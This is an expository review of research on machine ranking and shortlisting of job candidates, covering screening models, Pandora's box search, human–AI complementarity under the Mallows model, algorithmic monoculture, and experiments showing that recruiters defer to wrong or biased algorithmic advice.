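A separate test made that comparison using records of 7,890 people in entry-level jobs at a Fortune 500 company, with 120 measures taken at hiring and later ratings from their supervisors. The researchers trained the same small neural network for each objective, then measured how many candidates each version had to send to interview for the final hires, 10% of the pool, to reach a given quality. To reach 90% of the best possible quality, the selection version had to send 27% of candidates and the screening version 24%. In a pool of 1,000, that is 240 interviews instead of 270, or 11% fewer. Across the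 quality levels tested, the reduction ranged from 6% to 14%, and on simulated data from 6% to 18%.

The researchers held no interviews for this test and instead assumed an interviewer who always picked the best people from the shortlist, subject to equal selection rates. Everyone in the data had already been hired, so the test leaves out the applicants the company turned down. The 11% is best read as what the new ranking could save with excellent interviewers, and only under a strict fairness requirement.

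### When interviewers make mistakes

Real interviews are far from perfect. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of people like Alice and people like Bob. The interviewer sees each person's true quality plus a random error, and passes anyone who appears to reach 4.5. The average quality of those who pass depends on the interview's validity. The two middle rows below use Sackett and colleagues' validity estimates for structured and unstructured interviews.

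| Validity of the interview | Alice's average quality if she passes | Bob's average quality if he passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| 0.42 (structured) | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| 0.19 (unstructured) | 5.10 | 4.83 |
| 0 (useless) | 5.00 | 4.50 |

Bob's lead almost vanishes with a structured interview, and Alice becomes the better choice with an unstructured one, because the interviewer lets through too many people from Bob's weak half. The better choice switches at a validity of about 0.40, but that figure is specific to this example. An interviewer who also considered the candidate's record would do somewhat better. In general, though, the ranking should move back towards expected quality as interviews become noisier.

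An employer that doesn't know how well its interviews predict performance doesn't know how far to favour risky candidates, which limits this advice considerably. If it favours them anyway and its interviews are poor, it will hire more weak candidates than it would with an ordinary ranking.

### When interviews are scarce or expensive

Ranking strictly by quality given a pass can also produce strange shortlists. For example, a third candidate, Carol, might have a 1% chance of a quality of 9 and otherwise have a quality of 2. If she passes, her quality must be 9, so the formula ranks her above both Alice and Bob. An employer with 12 interview slots would waste nearly all of them on people like Carol. If interviews took no time or money, the employer could interview everyone and would need no ranking.

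With a limited number of slots, a better measure is the expected amount by which a candidate exceeds the bar, counting a failure as zero:

E[max(y − y0, 0) | x]

This score reflects both the chance of passing and the quality of those who pass. With a bar of 4.5, Bob scores 0.78, Alice 0.70 and Carol 0.045, so Bob still ranks first, but for a sounder reason.

By the same measure, risk matters less in insurance because frauds differ only in the money at stake. The insurer can rank claims by the probability of fraud times the amount it would save, minus the cost of investigating.

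In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman published a problem about the price of looking, known as *Pandora's box*. A searcher faces closed boxes with uncertain prizes, pays to open each one, and may keep one prize. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) applies this to hiring, with candidates as the boxes and interviews as the cost of opening them. Weitzman proved that the searcher should give each box a *reservation value*, σ, and open the boxes from the highest value down. The search stops once the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. For a cost c, σ is the number that solves

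E[max(y − σ, 0)] = c

*Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) gives the corresponding equation for a searcher who wants the lowest price. A box's reservation value depends only on its own prize and cost, so an employer could calculate it for each candidate separately. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a box that the searcher should open second because of its lower reservation value, even though it has a higher average prize, a lower cost and less variance than its rival.

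If an interview costs 0.1 units of quality, Bob's reservation value is 6.5 and Alice's is 5.9, so the employer should interview Bob first. The order reverses only when an interview costs about 0.97 units, nearly one standard deviation of Alice's quality. At very high costs, a candidate's reservation value is close to expected quality minus the cost, so the order matches the selection ranking again. An employer facing such costs might prefer to hire without an interview. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* allows this, but found no evidence that Weitzman's simple kind of solution still applies.

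In this example, then, the accuracy of interviews matters more than their price. The length of the shortlist also matters. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) notes that, in a similar model, a selection process behaves much like a single-stage one when its shortlist is barely longer than its list of hires.

### Ranking by upside in real applications

Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence from actual applicants, having built a second model for the firm described earlier. Their standard model ranks applicants by its best estimate of each one's chance of being hired. The second model uses an optimistic estimate instead, so when two applicants have the same best estimate, it ranks the one whose estimate is less certain higher.

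The researchers estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the people the standard model picked for interview and 27% of those the optimistic model picked, compared with 10% of those its recruiters picked. Favouring applicants it was uncertain about therefore made the optimistic model somewhat less accurate than the standard one, but it still did far better than the recruiters. It also picked more Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 24.3% of its picks, compared with 4.2% of the standard model's and 9.4% of the firm's actual interviewees.

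These results support Xu and Zhang only indirectly, because the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Li and colleagues' model gives a bonus to applicants unlike those the firm has interviewed before, to learn how such people turn out. That bonus shrinks towards zero with enough data. But Bob would remain a gamble even if the firm had interviewed thousands of people with his record, because half of them are weak.

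### A screener that does not copy the manager

Li and colleagues measured success by the share of interviews that led to a hire. A machine can raise that share just by finding people the managers will like. The study's limited data on performance ratings and promotions suggested that its models were not sacrificing quality. But a manager has less to add when the machine shares their tastes.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis model this problem by giving each candidate a true quality, a screening score from the machine and a score from the hiring manager. Each score has its own validity, and the correlation between the two scores is θ. They prove that, for given validities, the hires are best when θ is zero and get worse as θ rises, at least up to a limit set by the two validities.

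Combining similar scores adds less because they repeat the same information. Suppose the machine and the manager each have a validity of 0.5, and the employer combines their scores with the best possible weights. If θ is the correlation between the scores, the combined validity is √(0.5 / (1 + θ)). That is 0.71 when θ is 0, 0.59 when it is 0.43, and close to 0.50 when the two nearly always agree. A shortlist followed by an interview combines the scores less efficiently, and similar scores still repeat information.

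Two good judges are unlikely to give uncorrelated scores, because both follow quality. If each has a validity of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, their scores still correlate at 0.25. An employer can try to avoid shared error, as when the machine and the manager both overrate graduates of the same few universities.

A model trained on managers' past decisions will rank candidates as much like the managers as the data allow. One trained on job performance is built to predict quality, though its rankings may still happen to resemble the managers'. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest training on both, so that the model predicts performance while avoiding overlap with the managers' scores. If two vendors' tools are equally accurate, they advise a firm to choose the one that agrees less with its managers.

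### Equal shortlists and unequal hires

The same correlation helps explain why a balanced shortlist often fails to produce balanced hires. Some employers require equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Where most applicants are men, this means a lower cutoff for women, so the shortlisted women have lower machine scores on average. A manager who judges by the same criteria will also score them lower, even without any bias. If the manager's scores match the machine's perfectly, the policy doesn't change the proportion of women hired, and if the two are unrelated, half the hires are women.

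To find out how similar the two sets of criteria are, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. They trained one model to predict from the résumé whether a candidate passed the first screening, and another to predict whether a candidate got past the first interview. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. The correlation was 0.49 in finance and accounting jobs and 0.35 in legal and public relations jobs, perhaps because résumés show technical skills better than social ones.

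The figure probably overstates how much managers and screeners agree. Both models read the same résumé, but a real manager also reacts to what the candidate says in the interview.

The researchers then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. On average, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. Correlation only partly explains engineering's poor result. Finance had a higher correlation, but women made up 45% of its finalists, largely because they were 35% of its applicants. A company that sees women's share fall from 50% to 41% may suspect its managers of discrimination, but in the model this happens even when managers treat men and women alike.

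Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a different shortlist. It still has equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, but they are chosen so that the manager's predicted scores for the two groups are as close as possible. In their simulations, more women were hired with this method than with any of the six others. The loss of quality was small, especially when neither the machine nor the manager predicted quality well.

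The researchers had no performance data, so they simulated the quality scores using assumed validities. They also assumed that managers would not change their behaviour, though a manager who knows about the policy might start to doubt the women on the list. The method requires each candidate's gender. The researchers treat equal shortlists as a permitted alternative to hiring quotas. But Xu and Zhang keep such information from their algorithm, and note that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting employment test results by race or sex. That ban could make separate cutoffs hard to defend.

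### Recommendations designed for the person who receives them

A machine can also give advice about each candidate, and the most accurate advice isn't necessarily the most useful. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, analyse a machine that can recommend hiring, recommend not hiring, or make no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never leads a manager to do the opposite, so she either follows it or decides as she would have without it.

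A recommendation matters only when the manager would otherwise have decided differently and is willing to follow it. A designer should therefore ask what is best for the candidates whose outcomes the advice will change, who may be quite unlike the average candidate with the same record.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each player decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants and could earn a bonus for a correct decision. The player saw only the role an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

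The "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring any type in which at least half the applicants were good. The "complementary" algorithm used the same rule but left engineers out of the calculation, because players already knew to hire them. The two differed only on type E, where most of the other applicants were bad but the good engineers raised the share of good applicants to at least half. Two "triage" algorithms made no recommendation for some types and left those decisions to the player.

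| Advice the players received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Triage | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

If players had followed every recommendation, the complementary algorithm could have done no better than the predictive one, which was the most accurate possible without knowing the role. The complementary algorithm did better because players often overruled it, usually on engineers and usually correctly. They went against 25.6% of its recommendations, compared with 19.7% of the predictive algorithm's. A perfectly rational player would have done best with complementary triage, making one mistake in 25. Actual players did about as well with the simpler complementary advice as with triage, perhaps because they found it harder to interpret the lack of a recommendation.

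The game made good design unusually easy. Players could look at a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of the algorithm, and the designers knew exactly what the players knew. A real employer would have to work out where its managers go wrong, and would need experiments to learn how they respond to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on managers' mistakes when the only records available are of decisions made without its help. But many of those mistakes would be hidden by selective labels, because an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires.

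Applying the result to a shortlist also requires care. The complementary algorithm could safely ignore the engineers because every player saw every applicant. If the same algorithm had selected the applicants shown to players, it would have removed the type E engineers, all of whom were good, and no player could have chosen them.

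## When a shortlist and a human choice beat either alone

A person and a machine that are equally good at finding the best candidate can do better together than either does alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) identifies when it occurs in a setting where a machine passes k of n candidates to a human, who then picks one. The measure of success is the chance that the human picks the best of all n candidates. If k is 1, the machine decides alone, and if k equals n, the human does.

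In the basic version, the human sees the shortlist without its order, and the two judges' errors are unrelated.

### The Mallows model

Both judges, the machine and the human, make mistakes when they rank the candidates. The *Mallows model*, a standard statistical model of imperfect rankings, measures the error in a ranking by the number of pairs in the wrong order. Each additional wrong pair makes a ranking less likely by a factor of e^φ, where φ is the judge's accuracy. Every order is equally likely at φ = 0, while each additional wrong pair makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely at φ = 1.

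Suppose there are three candidates, and A is truly better than B, who is better than C. A judge with φ = 1 produces the six possible rankings with these probabilities:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2.4% |

A comes first in the top two rows, so either judge alone finds the best candidate 66.5% of the time.

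### Three candidates, a shortlist of two

Now the machine passes its top two candidates to a human with the same accuracy. There are three possible shortlists:

| Shortlist | How often the machine passes it | How often the human then picks A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| A and C | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| B and C | 9.0% | never | 0% |

Together they find A 69.3% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than either alone.

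The whole gain comes from the second row, where the shortlist is A and C. When the shortlist is A and B, the machine and the human each order the pair correctly 73.1% of the time. When it is A and C, the machine is still right only 73.1% of the time, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the order of just one pair. The human orders A and C more reliably, having ranked the candidates separately from the machine and possibly put B between them.

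With three candidates and two equally accurate judges, the gain is never much larger than this. It falls to about one percentage point if each judge alone finds the best candidate either 40% or 87% of the time.

### Why two equal judges always gain

Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two helps equally accurate, independent judges at every value of φ and in any pool of three or more. Their proof compares rescues, where the machine ranks someone else first but the human picks A, with spoilings, where the machine ranks A first but the human picks someone else.

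Swapping A with the machine's first choice in both rankings turns each rescue into a matching spoiling. Suppose the machine ranks C, A, B and the human ranks A, B, C. The shortlist is C and A, and the human rescues A by choosing it over C. After the swap, the machine ranks A, C, B and the human ranks C, B, A, so the human spoils the machine's correct first choice by choosing C. The two rankings together have two pairs in the wrong order in the rescue and four in the spoiling, so the rescue is about 7.4 times as likely.

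With a shortlist of two, the swap always removes exactly one wrong pair from the machine's ranking and adds at least one to the human's. Each rescue is therefore at least as likely as the spoiling it is matched with, and some are more likely. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) later extended the result to every shortlist length from 2 to n − 1.

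### Anchoring as a mathematical condition

*Anchoring* is the pull of the machine's ranking on the reviewer's judgement. The model represents it by a weight, w, from 0 to 1. The reviewer's errors scatter around the true order when w is 0 and around the machine's order when w is 1.

Donahue and colleagues prove that with full anchoring, the pair always does worse than the machine alone, regardless of how accurate each is or how many candidates the human sees. In the example, a fully anchored human picks the machine's first choice 73.1% of the time and its second choice otherwise. A is the machine's first choice 66.5% of the time and its second choice 24.5% of the time, so the pair picks A only 55.2% of the time.

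A reviewer who always approved the machine's first choice would do better than that, at 66.5%. The fully anchored reviewer in this model still departs from the ranking, but has no independent information to justify doing so. An organisation that treats overrides as proof of human judgement could therefore be counting random departures from the ranking.

Partial anchoring is enough to remove the benefit. In the three-candidate example, the gain disappears when w reaches about 0.22. Donahue and colleagues also simulated pools of five and found that anchored pairs kept an advantage only when w was small or the shortlist was short. When anchoring is strong, the best shortlist can be a single name. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real reviewers anchor. The model is somewhat pessimistic because it excludes reviewers who weigh the machine's order sensibly against other evidence.

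### How unequal the two can be

The pair can still beat both members when one is more accurate than the other, but only if the gap is small enough. With the same three candidates and a human with φ = 1, who finds A 66.5% of the time alone, the pair does better than either member as long as the machine's φ is between about 0.74 and 1.14. A machine working alone finds A 58.7% of the time at the bottom of that range and 70.4% at the top. The human therefore gains from a machine up to about eight points worse, but a machine more than about four points better does better deciding alone.

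This asymmetry holds at every level of accuracy. For three candidates and a shortlist of two, Donahue and colleagues prove that a more accurate human always gains if the machine's φ is at most 0.3 lower and is at least the human's φ divided by 1.3. When the machine is more accurate, their formulas show a gain only if its φ is no more than about 0.14 higher.

The human's accuracy matters more because the human acts last. In the example, A is on the shortlist 91% of the time, but the human picks A from those shortlists only 76% of the time. A better machine can raise only the first figure, and by at most nine percentage points.

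In one example, two judges working alone find A 66.5% and 74.2% of the time. If the weaker judge draws up the shortlist and the better one makes the final choice, the pair finds A 74.3% of the time. If they swap roles, the pair finds A 71.4% of the time, less often than the better judge alone. Simulations with ten candidates and normally distributed errors showed the same asymmetry.

This is a problem for employers, because Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas predict job performance better than experts do. If φ in the three-candidate model is set to match how often each orders a random pair correctly, it is about 0.5 for the formulas and 0.3 for the experts. The machine's lead of 0.2 exceeds the model's limit of about 0.08. By this reckoning, a human final choice helps only if something at that stage, such as a structured interview, makes the human more accurate than the experts in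 those studies.

### When human and machine want different things

So far, the machine and the human have had the same true ranking as their target. Song and colleagues let the machine's target differ from the human's and found that some disagreement helps. In their example, a driver choosing among three routes picks the best 90% of the time and the second best otherwise. If a map service offers her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best, because she never confuses those two.

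If only the best candidate has any value, the ideal machine provably ranks that candidate first and the others in reverse order. Suppose the machine in the three-candidate example aims for the order A, C, B. On its own, it still ranks A first 66.5% of the time. But it now usually sends the human A and C, and C is easy to reject, so the success rate of the machine and human together rises from 69.3% to 74.0%.

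However, the human's mistakes become worse. The chance of ending up with C roughly doubles, from 6.2% to 12.8%. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the reversed machine helps only when B is worth less than about 0.42. Two good applicants for the same job are often closer in value than that, so an employer would rarely want to fill its shortlist with weak candidates on purpose. Song and colleagues derive general conditions that are consistent with this. Disagreement about candidates near the top does harm, and almost any disagreement does harm when the human is very inaccurate. Disagreement helps when the human is reasonably accurate and one candidate is far more valuable than those the machine misorders.

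A single ranking may also serve several managers who want different people. The ranking with the highest total benefit can leave a minority of them worse off than if they had chosen without it. Song and colleagues tested this on about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, where a single three-item menu had to serve everyone. Once people knew their own tastes well enough, knowing them more accurately reduced the share of people any single menu could help. By analogy, a company-wide shortlist should work better for managers who are unsure what they want than for managers with clear and differing requirements.

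### Employers who can see who is already employed

Employers often know something about candidates that the ranking leaves out. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) studies an employer who sees whether each ranked candidate is "busy", meaning already employed, or "free". Good candidates are more likely to be busy, so being busy is a favourable sign. But a busy candidate may turn the offer down, which divides that candidate's expected value by γ. The employer can make only one offer.

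In the simplest case, one candidate is a star and the others are worth nothing. The best pick is then always the highest-ranked free candidate or the highest-ranked busy one. Let r be the factor by which the odds of being free are higher for an ordinary candidate than for the star. If the top-ranked candidate is free and the first busy one is in position j, the employer should pick the busy one when

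r / γ > (chance the star is ranked first) / (chance the star is ranked in position j)

In one example, r is about 6.5 and γ is 1.5, so the left side is about 4.3. The ranking puts the star first 37% of the time and fourth 10% of the time, a ratio of about 3.7. Because this is below 4.3, the employer should take a busy candidate from as far down as fourth place. For fifth place the ratio is 6.3, so the employer should choose the top-ranked candidate instead. If γ is 15, the preference reverses, and the employer should look for a free candidate near the top.

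In this model, a more accurate ranking always benefits the employer and leaves less of the list worth searching. It can also lead the employer to pick the top-ranked candidate less often. Greater accuracy more often puts the best candidate first, but that person usually already has a job, so an employer looking for someone available passes them over. A vendor that judged its software by how often clients picked the top-ranked candidate could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure. Greater accuracy can also make such an employer more likely to pick someone who already has a job.

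### Many employers, one ranking

The benefit of a second judge depends on the two judges making unrelated errors, and employers that buy the same software share its errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a somewhat more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other chooses, but when both use it, their hires are worse on average than if both had used human evaluators.

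The three candidates from the earlier example have values of 2, 1 and 0. The human evaluators have φ = 1 and the algorithm has φ = 1.1.

| What the firm uses | What the other firm uses | Average value of the firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.315 |
| Algorithm | Human | 1.348 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1.308 |
| Human | Algorithm | 1.302 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, but once both have switched, both are slightly worse off than at the start. This is because the firm that hires second usually gets the algorithm's second choice when both use the same ranking. If each firm used its own evaluator, the second firm would get the first choice from a separate ranking, possibly a good candidate whom the other firm's evaluator underrated.

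The loss in this example is about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates, but they centred the candidates' values on zero, so a small absolute loss looks large as a percentage. With three firms and four candidates, they found average values of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. The effect also depends on the kind of error. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates, sharing one was better than ranking independently with equal accuracy.

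Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that each choose a ranking in their own interest together get at least half the value that the best combination of rankings would bring, however many firms and rankings there are. The proof requires that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. No guarantee above half is possible under these conditions. In the worst case, two candidates are almost equally valuable and the rest are worthless. Every firm chooses a ranking that reliably identifies the better of the two but gives no information about the other, who almost certainly goes unhired.

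A loss of half would be a disaster in a real labour market, so the theorem is less reassuring than the small losses in the worked examples. Those examples also assume a fairly small gap in accuracy between the shared algorithm and the humans. If the algorithm is much better, everyone gains from using it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a similar case for variety, with a similar condition, that several algorithms give better information than one if that one is only about as good as each of the others.

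Total quality also doesn't measure who gets left out. In the pymetrics records, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received "do not recommend" for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against many applications. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52. But when they drew positions from a more realistic range for each person, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

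These figures don't separate shared errors from shared accuracy. If the games measured real ability, weak applicants would fail more often everywhere, even with separate vendors. The researchers compared the figures with an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, in which rejections did look independent. But that study deliberately made its résumés equally appealing, so the firms had few differences in quality to agree about.

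In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms hire directly from the ranking. If each firm instead interviewed its own shortlist, the firms' choices would become somewhat more independent, but only among candidates the shared software had let through.

### Large pools, several hires and the cost of looking

The Mallows model makes choosing from large pools look too easy. A judge with φ = 1 finds the best of three candidates 66.5% of the time and the best of 300 candidates 63.2% of the time, because the model treats every pair of candidates next to each other in the true ranking as equally easy to tell apart. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, the top two scorers of 1,000 are in the right order only about 55% of the time, which corresponds to a φ of 0.2. At that φ, the gain in the three-candidate example is about one point.

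The shortlist model is also limited to picking the one best candidate, whereas a college fills thousands of places and a fraud team investigates hundreds of claims. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under the same conditions that make firms prefer independent rankings, a committee filling two posts should rank the remaining candidates again after its first hire instead of taking the second name on its list.

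However, the model leaves out fatigue. It assumes that a person working alone can rank all n candidates without losing accuracy, which no recruiter could do with 300 files. A shortlist therefore probably improves on an unaided human by more than it does in the model. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models limited attention differently, with an algorithm that chooses which parts of an application a manager sees.

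Human evaluation also costs money, which the shortlist model leaves out. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, pay for each evaluation from a fixed budget. Their method can use ratings first to find the promising candidates, then side-by-side comparisons to order them. If hiring the best candidate is worth $50,000 more to an employer than hiring one of the others, a gain of 2.8 percentage points in the chance of finding that candidate is worth about $1,400. Two final interviews that cost more than $700 each would cancel that gain.

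## Controlled experiments on reviewers who see machine rankings

In the shortlist model, even moderate influence from the machine's ranking removes the benefit of a human final choice. Researchers can measure this influence in experiments by giving similar reviewers the same files with and without a recommendation. They can also make the recommendation wrong on purpose.

### The average across many experiments

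Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people who made the final decision with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone.

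The losses came mainly from decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the shortlist model, in which the more accurate judge should choose last, but only loosely, because the pooled experiments covered many kinds of task besides choosing from a shortlist.

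Newer studies are slightly more encouraging. *Confirmation bias* notes that Vaccaro and her co-authors found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, covers a more recent and almost entirely different set of studies. It found that people performed better with AI than without it, but did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

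*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the pessimistic average to too little attention to human learning. Reviewers who never find out which decisions were right have little chance to learn when to trust the machine. This criticism is fair if the experiments are meant to test what people could achieve. But recruiters seldom get such feedback at work either, because of selective labels, so experiments without it may be fairly realistic.

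### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In the best-known experiment on recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They read 44 applications one at a time and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers.

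The recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their assigned AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The remaining 32 applications counted towards the results. One group had no AI. Each of the other groups had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. The table shows the results, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

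| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' correct decisions | Recommendations they followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI, but the evidence is thin. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, but is still only about 0.2 points (p ≈ 0.05). The evidence on attention is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, although they did not open significantly more sections of the file.

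### Dell'Acqua's model of effort

The model behind the experiment explains why a better machine might lead to worse decisions. A candidate is either good or weak, and the reviewer gains 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Before deciding, the reviewer can give up C, an amount below one half, to study the file, which always reveals whether the candidate is good.

The machine gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1. Its density is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for weak ones, so a measures the machine's precision. At a = 1 the signal is useless, and as a grows it becomes perfect. If a share p of candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with signal s is good is

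p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

A reviewer who skips the file picks the likelier answer, so studying it is worth the cost, C, only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise machine pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, so fewer files are worth studying. The table shows this for a pool in which half the candidates are good and C is 0.1.

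| Machine's accuracy alone | Files the reviewer studies | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

Errors rise and then fall as the machine improves. The reviewer is acting reasonably, since for them the effort saved by moving from the 75% machine to the 85% one outweighs the accuracy lost. But the extra mistakes harm the employer.

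The model assumes that studying a file reveals the truth, and it implies that distrusting the machine can never do harm. The recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time on their own, so distrust made their decisions less accurate. Those with the AI that was 85% accurate could have gained about 11 points by following every recommendation. They overrode about 26 in every 100, and to end up at 74% they must have overturned roughly 18 correct recommendations while fixing about 8 wrong ones. They lost accuracy by trusting their own judgement too much rather than by paying too little attention.

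Recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong still overrode about 15% of its recommendations. Experienced recruiters gained 11 points from this AI and inexperienced ones 17, probably because experienced recruiters were more willing to act on their own judgement. With the 75% AI, experienced recruiters gained about three points and inexperienced ones almost nothing. Dell'Acqua sees this as a sign that experts have more to add to an imperfect machine, but the differences are small.

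### How far wrong advice pulls people

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice even when one's own evidence points the other way. An earlier experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), allows a fairly clean measurement of it. The researchers showed online workers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people in a given occupation, such as surgeons. The other four were in an occupation that the researchers' models often confused with it, such as physicians. Some workers saw picks from a neural network or from a simpler model based on word counts, and others saw random picks.

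Averaged over six occupations, the results were as follows. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the advice | Advice alone | Workers with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% |
| Random picks | 50% | 57% |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% |
| Word-count model | 83% | 72% |

Random recommendations strongly influenced workers' decisions, although they appear not to have reduced average accuracy. When a random recommendation was wrong, workers accepted it 62% of the time, so they were right only 38% of the time. To average 57%, they must have been right about 75% of the time when the recommendation was correct. Random advice therefore moved their accuracy by nearly 20 points in each direction, and the two effects cancelled out.

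The two real models, a word-count model and a neural network, were about equally accurate. Workers captured about 55% of the improvement they could have had by copying the word-count model, but only about 30% with the neural network. They also accepted more of the word-count model's wrong recommendations, 76% compared with 62% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a word-count model easier to understand. But the workers saw only the models' picks, in the same layout each time, so perhaps the word-count model's mistakes looked more plausible.

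Bad algorithmic advice can sway professional recruiters too. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 French professionals who screen applications to compare two résumés for a post as HR manager, one clearly closer to the job description. With no advice, 35.8% ranked the weaker résumé first, compared with 55.4% when an algorithm recommended it and 40% when the head of a recruitment agency did. The effect of the agency head's advice on the scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

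The recruiters nevertheless rated the human expert as more trustworthy than the algorithm. An employer therefore can't find out how much its recruiters rely on a ranking by asking whether they trust it. The algorithm's wrong advice did harm in this experiment, but its correct advice barely changed the scores. More experienced recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong algorithm. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux point out that this need not be blind obedience, because a recruiter may reasonably suppose that the software has detected something in the file that a person missed.

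### From biased recommendations to biased choices

If reviewers follow wrong advice, they may also pass on a machine's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 American adults recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two came from one other racial group, and earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified. Names and student societies signalled race. The researchers made up the AI's recommendations to favour one group or neither.

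Participants had to choose three people, so they had to favour one of the two groups. For well-paid jobs, they favoured the White candidates 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, favouring White candidates about 74% of the time (a rate based on tests of real language models), participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices considerably when the AI favoured only non-White candidates.

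These participants had little reason to reject the AI's recommendations because the four qualified candidates were nearly equal. Following the AI did not make their choices worse, and someone who used it only to break ties would have behaved the same way. The result is still relevant to hiring because many candidates on a real shortlist are also nearly tied. A biased AI could then determine who gets an interview without any reviewer noticing a bad recommendation.

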